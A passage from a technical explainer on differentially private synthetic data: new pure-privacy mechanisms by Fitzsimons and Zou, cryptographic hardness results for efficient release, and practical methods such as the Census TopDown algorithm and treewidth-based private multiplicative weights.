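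In a typical transcript, the evidence for one database over its neighbour grows only like √T. In a few unlikely transcripts, all the evidence favours the same database, and the total grows like T. Approximate privacy can count the probability of these transcripts in δ, but pure privacy requires a bound that holds for every transcript. The mechanism cannot just discard the bad transcripts, because it might discard different ones for two neighbouring databases, and an outcome possible for one would then be impossible for the other.

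#### Fitzsimons's envelope

Fitzsimons changed the probabilities of the transcripts. Let p_D(y) be the probability of transcript y when the database is D. The new mechanism gives y the weight

max over all databases D′ of e^(−(ε/2)·dist(D, D′)) · p_D′(y),

where dist counts the records in which D and D′ differ, and then divides by the total weight. A transcript that is likely for some nearby database thus keeps a reasonable weight for D too. Changing one record of D changes every distance by at most 1, and so each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Privacy then follows as it does for the exponential mechanism.

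Accuracy is harder to prove, because the extra weight may go to transcripts that lead to bad answers. There are too many databases within R changes of D to add up their contributions one by one. Fitzsimons adapted the sampling argument behind SmallDB. A small random sample of the R changes has nearly the same effect on a transcript's probability as all of them together, so a short list of such samples covers every database within R changes. The combined weight grows more slowly with R than the penalty e^(−εR/2) shrinks, and the total before rescaling is at most 1 + 2e, about 6.4. A companion proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verifies both the privacy and the accuracy. But the mechanism must take a maximum over all |X|^n databases for each of exponentially many transcripts.

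#### Zou's smoothing

Zou kept the selection process the same and changed its input, a histogram of how many patients have each possible record. Zou treated the logarithm of a transcript's probability as a smooth function of these counts. Pure privacy then amounts to a limit on how steep this function can be.

Let λ be the strength with which each round favours badly answered queries. The slope of the transcript's log-probability in any one count can reach 2λT, and keeping this below ε requires λ to be at most about ε/T, which leads back to the cube. The second derivative in each round equals −λ² times the variance of a quantity between −1 and 1, so over all rounds it is never below −λ²T. A steep slope therefore cannot level off quickly. If the slope at some point is s, the log-probability keeps rising for at least s/(λ²T) and gains at least s²/(2λ²T). If the slope is 10λ√T, some nearby histogram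 makes the same transcript at least e^50 times as likely.

Zou's algorithm exploits this by very occasionally adding noise to the input. Before the first round, each count independently receives Laplace noise of scale 8/ε with probability β/(32|X|), and otherwise stays as it is. A transcript's overall probability is then a mixture of its original value and, with a tiny weight, an average over nearby histograms. Where the original function is too steep, the nearby values are so much larger that the average dominates despite its tiny weight, and the slope of its logarithm is at most ε/8. The slope of the mixture is at most

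ε/8 + λ√T·√(2·ln(128|X|/β)).

Choosing λ to make the second term ε/8 gives a total of ε/4. Replacing a record changes two counts by 1 each, so the log-probability changes by at most ε/2, which is within the limit. λ now shrinks only with √T, so the cube becomes a square.

With probability at least 1 − β/32, the algorithm adds no noise to the histogram and runs on the exact data. Although the noise does not hide the counts, the possibility that it was added keeps any transcript from being much more likely for one database than for its neighbour. Zou says the idea of using the second derivative came from a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro about a different problem.

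The output is a weighted distribution over X, but the hospital can sample records from it to get an ordinary synthetic database. Sampling adds a small error, which is already included in SmallDB's proof.

### What the square is worth

The new bound has larger constants, so it improves on the earlier one only when the error has to be small. For all conjunctions on 20 attributes, with ε = 1 and β = 0.05, Zou's theorem and the earlier formula for SmallDB give these requirements.

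| Error α | SmallDB | Zou |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 million | 69 million |
| 0.01 | 2.5 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 0.001 | 2.5 trillion | 0.69 trillion |

The two bounds cross at an error of about 0.4 percentage points. Both 2026 theorems also use log|C| where the 2008 bound uses the VC dimension. When log|C| is much larger than the VC dimension, as it is for intervals on a fine grid, the 2008 bound can remain better down to smaller errors.

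Pure privacy still needs more data than approximate privacy when records have many attributes. Ignoring constants, the two requirements differ by a factor of √(log|X|/log(1/δ)). With 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and δ = one in a billion, the factor is about 6. With 20 attributes and the same δ, the formula gives approximate privacy no advantage. Hardt's lower bound means no purely private mechanism can close the gap for every query class.

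## Why the running time is exponential

SmallDB is slow for two reasons. It draws from |X|^m candidates (2^90,680 in the worked example), and to score each one it must find the worst error over every query in C. Blum, Ligett and Roth named efficient release as the main question they left open. Later work showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve the problem in general, even for some very simple query classes.

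### The cost of scoring one candidate

Blum and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that scoring even a single candidate can be hard. Suppose the hospital mixes its real records with a candidate's synthetic ones, giving the two groups equal total weight. Each query in C then becomes a rule that guesses "real" whenever its condition holds, and this rule is right with probability

1/2 + (Q(D) − Q(D̂))/2.

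If a query's answer is 0.08 higher on the real database than on the synthetic one, the query gives a rule that is right 54 per cent of the time. If the synthetic answer is higher, the opposite guess works. A candidate's worst error therefore measures how well the best rule in C distinguishes the two databases.

Agnostic learning means finding the best rule in a class C when none fits perfectly. Any set of labelled examples becomes a scoring problem if the positive examples go in one database and the negative ones in the other, so scoring is as hard as agnostic learning of C. Trying every conjunction on 100 attributes would mean checking 3^100 rules, or about 5 × 10^47.

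Even a fast agnostic learner would not make SmallDB fast, because the mechanism would still have to draw from its enormous list of candidates with the right probabilities. Blum and colleagues suggested drawing with a random walk over the candidates, but they did not find one that settles into those probabilities quickly.

### Polynomial in the size of the domain

Private multiplicative weights and MWEM avoid the list of candidates and run in time polynomial in n, |X| and |C|. But with d yes-or-no attributes, |X| = 2^d, so their running time is exponential in d, even though the n records take up only nd bits. Both algorithms keep a weight for every possible record, about a million weights at d = 20 and about 10^30 at d = 100. An efficient algorithm would need to run in time polynomial in n and d.

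### Signed records

The first evidence that no such algorithm exists came from digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. In the strong form needed here, someone who has seen many signed messages, but not the secret key, cannot feasibly produce a new valid message-signature pair. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

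*On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release* (Dwork, Naor et al., 2009) considers a database in which each record is a random message with its signature, and all the messages are signed with the same secret key. One query computes the fraction of records with a valid signature. The true answer is 1, so a synthetic database with an error below 1 on this query must contain at least one validly signed message. An efficient mechanism cannot forge one, so it must have copied a real record.

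Differential privacy rules out copying the original messages into the synthetic data. If one person's record had held a different random message, the mechanism could have included the original message only by chance, with probability at most 4,534/2^100 for 100-bit messages and 4,534 synthetic records. Under pure differential privacy, this probability is at most e^ε times as large when the original message is in the data. For a million real records and ε = 1, the probability that any original message appears in the synthetic data is therefore at most about 10^−20.

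SmallDB succeeds on this database if it has unlimited time. Its list includes every possible combination of message and signature, so scoring the whole list amounts to forging signatures by brute force.

The query class must be fixed before anyone sees the data, so this version of the proof needs a separate query for every possible public key. Dwork and colleagues also gave a version with only polynomially many queries. Each record carries its public key, and one query checks whether the signature is valid under that key. A mechanism could then generate its own key pair and sign new messages with it. To prevent this, other queries check individual bits of the key's encoding under an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of different keys differ in many places. An accurate synthetic database must then contain a record with a valid signature and most of these bits correct, so its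 key must be the original one.

Releasing synthetic data is also hard when the domain is small but the query class is exponentially large. In another construction by Dwork and colleagues, the domain has slightly more than n² possible records. Each record pairs an input with the output of a secret function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The class has one query for each possible secret function, which measures the fraction of records that match that function. An efficient mechanism cannot reliably predict the outputs for inputs missing from the real database, so most of the matching records in its synthetic database must be copied from the real one.

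### Two-way marginals

No analyst would ask a query that runs a signature check, but a hardness result also holds for two-way marginals, a simpler class. *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data* (Ullman and Vadhan, 2020; first presented in 2011) showed that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time private algorithm can produce synthetic data that keeps every two-way marginal within a certain constant error, for any number of records polynomial in d.

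Their proof replaces each signed message with a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) that its signature is valid. A PCP is written so that a reader can catch a false claim with reasonable probability by checking a few randomly chosen bits. Vadhan explains the argument for three-way marginals, where it is simplest. The PCP theorem turns the signature check into a long list of conditions on three columns each, such as "column 4 is 1, or column 9 is 0, or column 17 is 1". The encoding of a validly signed message meets all of them. For some constant a, an efficient algorithm can decode any record that meets more than a fraction 1 − a of the conditions into a validly signed message.

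Every record in the real database meets every condition. A condition fails for only one setting of its three columns, so the fraction of records that meet it is 1 minus a three-way marginal. If the synthetic database has error below *a*, more than a fraction 1 − *a* of its records meet each condition. On average, then, a synthetic record meets more than a fraction 1 − *a* of the conditions, so at least one record must do so. Decoding that record gives a validly signed message, which the mechanism has either forged or copied.

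With two columns per condition, the encodings can meet only a fixed fraction of the conditions, because a fast algorithm can find a record that meets them all whenever one exists. The rest of the argument is similar.

The proof does not cover errors above its constant. Ullman and Vadhan expected that better PCPs would bring the constant for three-way marginals close to 1/8. This approach cannot bring it above 1/8, because purely random records already meet 7/8 of the conditions on average.

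Noisy answers to the same queries are easy to compute. With 100 attributes there are 19,800 two-way marginals, and a hospital can count each one and add Laplace noise. At ε = 1 and with 10 million records, all the answers are within about 1.3 percentage points of the truth with 95 per cent probability. Finding artificial records that fit these answers is hard. Dwork and colleagues showed how to do this with a linear program, but it has a variable for every possible record in X, so it takes exponential time.

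A slightly looser format can avoid the problem. Ullman and Vadhan showed that, for queries that depend on a fixed number of columns, a list of artificial records works if users adjust each query's average by a published linear correction. Publishing several synthetic databases and taking the median of their answers does not avoid the problem for all such queries.

### Other forms of output

The known hardness results for output in any format come from traitor tracing, a computational relative of the fingerprinting codes described earlier. A broadcaster gives each subscriber a different key, and every key decrypts every broadcast. If some subscribers combine their keys to build a pirate decoder, a tracing algorithm can identify at least one of the keys they used.

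Dwork and colleagues treated the keys as the records of a database. Each possible encrypted bit defines a query, which is the fraction of the keys that decrypt it to 1. For a properly encrypted bit the true answer is 0 or 1, so rounding any answer with an error below 1/2 recovers the bit. Any accurate and efficient summary of the database is therefore a pirate decoder, and tracing it exposes someone's record.

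These results need a large query class, a large domain or both, depending on the tracing scheme. *Strong Hardness of Privacy from Weak Traitor Tracing* (Kowalczyk, Malkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that either is enough. Some classes of about n^7 queries are hard over an exponentially large domain, and some exponentially large classes are hard over a domain of about n^7 possible records. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful way of scrambling programs whose existence was then still in doubt.

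One-way functions alone are enough to prove hardness if the queries are part of the input instead of fixed in advance. Jonathan Ullman proved in *Answering n^{2+o(1)} Counting Queries with Differential Privacy is Hard* (2012) that no efficient private mechanism can then answer many more than n² arbitrary queries. Independent noise is therefore close to the best an efficient mechanism can do for arbitrary queries under approximate privacy.

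The queries in these proofs all run decryption procedures. In 2017 Vadhan listed finding evidence of hardness for any natural query class, when the output can take any form, as an open problem. For marginals, Ullman and Vadhan cite algorithms that avoid synthetic data and run in time 2^(d^(1−c)) for some constant c > 0, which is less than exponential but more than polynomial.

Another barrier does not depend on cryptography. Blum and colleagues reported in 2013 that Gupta and others had studied mechanisms that use the data only through statistical queries, as almost all known mechanisms do. Such mechanisms can release exactly the classes that are agnostically learnable through statistical queries. A mechanism of this kind that makes only polynomially many queries therefore cannot release all conjunctions with an error that shrinks towards zero.

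### A fast algorithm for intervals

Blum, Ligett and Roth found efficient algorithms for two special cases. The first is intervals on a line with 2^d possible values. The algorithm divides the line into pieces that each hold about the same share of the records, then publishes a database with the same number of artificial records in each piece.

In the 2013 version, each piece holds about α/6 of the records. Starting from the lowest reading, the algorithm uses binary search to find the end of the first piece. It takes a noisy count of the records between the start and a trial endpoint, moves the endpoint left if the count is too high and right if it is too low, and halves the step each time. After at most d counts, it fixes the endpoint and starts on the next piece. There are at most 8/α pieces, so the search needs at most 8d/α noisy counts. For d = 20 and α = 0.1, that is 1,600 counts, compared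 with about 550 billion intervals.

Any interval contains some pieces entirely and cuts through at most two others. The pieces inside it contribute little error, because the synthetic database gives each one nearly the right share. Each piece that it cuts can add an error of about α/6. With the noise included, the total stays below α if

n ≥ (288d/(εα³)) · ln(8d/(αβ)).

For d = 20, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this comes to about 60 million records. SmallDB's formula gives about 3 million for the same task, so the fast algorithm needs about 20 times as much data here.

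The proof assumes that all readings are distinct, which is impossible with 60 million records and only a million possible values. Adding a few random digits to the end of each reading breaks the ties, but it lengthens the search and raises the bound somewhat.

The method extends to rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions. For intervals, later algorithms are much better. Vadhan describes a polynomial-time, purely private algorithm for thresholds with error of order d/(εn), the best possible. An interval is the difference between two thresholds, so its error is at most twice as large. Halving the error takes about twice as many records, while the 2008 method needs roughly eight times as many.

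### Halfspaces with a large margin

The other special case is halfspace queries. Each record is a point at distance 1 from the origin in d-dimensional space, and a query returns the fraction of points on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. For example, a query could return the fraction of patients whose medical risk score, a weighted sum of measurements, is above a cutoff.

Under pure privacy, it is impossible to answer every halfspace query accurately on continuous data. Blum and colleagues therefore required accuracy only for halfspaces with margin γ, meaning that no record lies within distance γ of the boundary. The 2008 version formulates this requirement as each answer being accurate for some halfspace close to the one requested.

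The algorithm multiplies every record by a random matrix that maps it into a space of T dimensions, where T depends on γ and α but not on d. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves the angles between points with high probability, so few records end up on the wrong side of a boundary that had a large margin. The algorithm then computes a noisy answer for each halfspace in a fixed, finite set that comes close to every possible halfspace in the smaller space. It repeats the whole process with many independent matrices.

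The hospital publishes the matrices, the fixed halfspaces and the noisy answers. To answer a query, a user projects the query's boundary with each matrix, looks up the noisy answer for the nearest fixed halfspace, and averages these answers. The output is a lookup table and contains no artificial records.

For fixed γ and α, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the constants are enormous. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the 2013 formula gives T = 5,609 and a minimum database size of more than 10^17,000 records.

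### How practice copes

The hardness proofs use specially constructed databases, so practical systems can still do well on ordinary data. These systems restrict the queries or the form of the distribution, or do not guarantee accuracy.

The US Census Bureau restricts the queries. Its TopDown algorithm produced synthetic records for the 2020 census from counts arranged in a hierarchy, in which blocks make up tracts, tracts make up counties and so on. The algorithm adds noise with a known distribution to each count. An optimisation step then makes the counts non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly, but this step introduces error that depends on the data.

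Many other systems select some marginals, measure them with noise and estimate a distribution that fits the results. In the practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that this approach still dominates private synthesis of tabular data, and that algorithms of more theoretical interest do not scale as well. They also warn that synthetic data is not automatically private, because a generative model trained without differential privacy can reproduce training records.

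Many of these systems avoid storing 2^d weights by using a graphical model, which builds the distribution out of small groups of related columns. Badih Ghazi and colleagues explain in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* that the accuracy guarantees vary. A 2017 method by Zhang and colleagues, which fits a network of dependencies between columns, has no proven guarantee. Later methods by McKenna and colleagues have results for marginals, but for squared error rather than the largest error.

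Other methods use optimisation software to search for artificial records that correct the worst answers. This search is NP-hard, so the software may be slow or fail on some inputs. Their proven error bounds are weaker than those for private multiplicative weights.

Ghazi and colleagues' own algorithm, from June 2026, guarantees a bound on the largest error, and its running time depends on the structure of the query class. They draw a graph with a node for each attribute and each query, and connect each query to the attributes it uses. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranging the groups in a tree. Each connected pair of nodes must share a group, and the groups containing any given node must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement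 that makes that size as small as possible.

The algorithm is a version of private multiplicative weights that never writes out the distribution p. The past updates determine p completely, so the algorithm stores only those updates and draws sample records from p when needed. It can draw these samples exactly by working through the tree one group at a time, in time that grows as 2 to the power of the treewidth and polynomially in everything else. Privacy comes from the way the algorithm selects queries, so drawing more samples does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Its bound for pure privacy still includes the cube of 1/α.

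If a hospital arranges 1,000 attributes in a row and asks only for the two-way marginals of neighbouring attributes, the treewidth is 2 and the algorithm is efficient. For all two-way marginals on d attributes, the treewidth is d − 1 and the running time is again exponential in d, as expected from Ullman and Vadhan's result.
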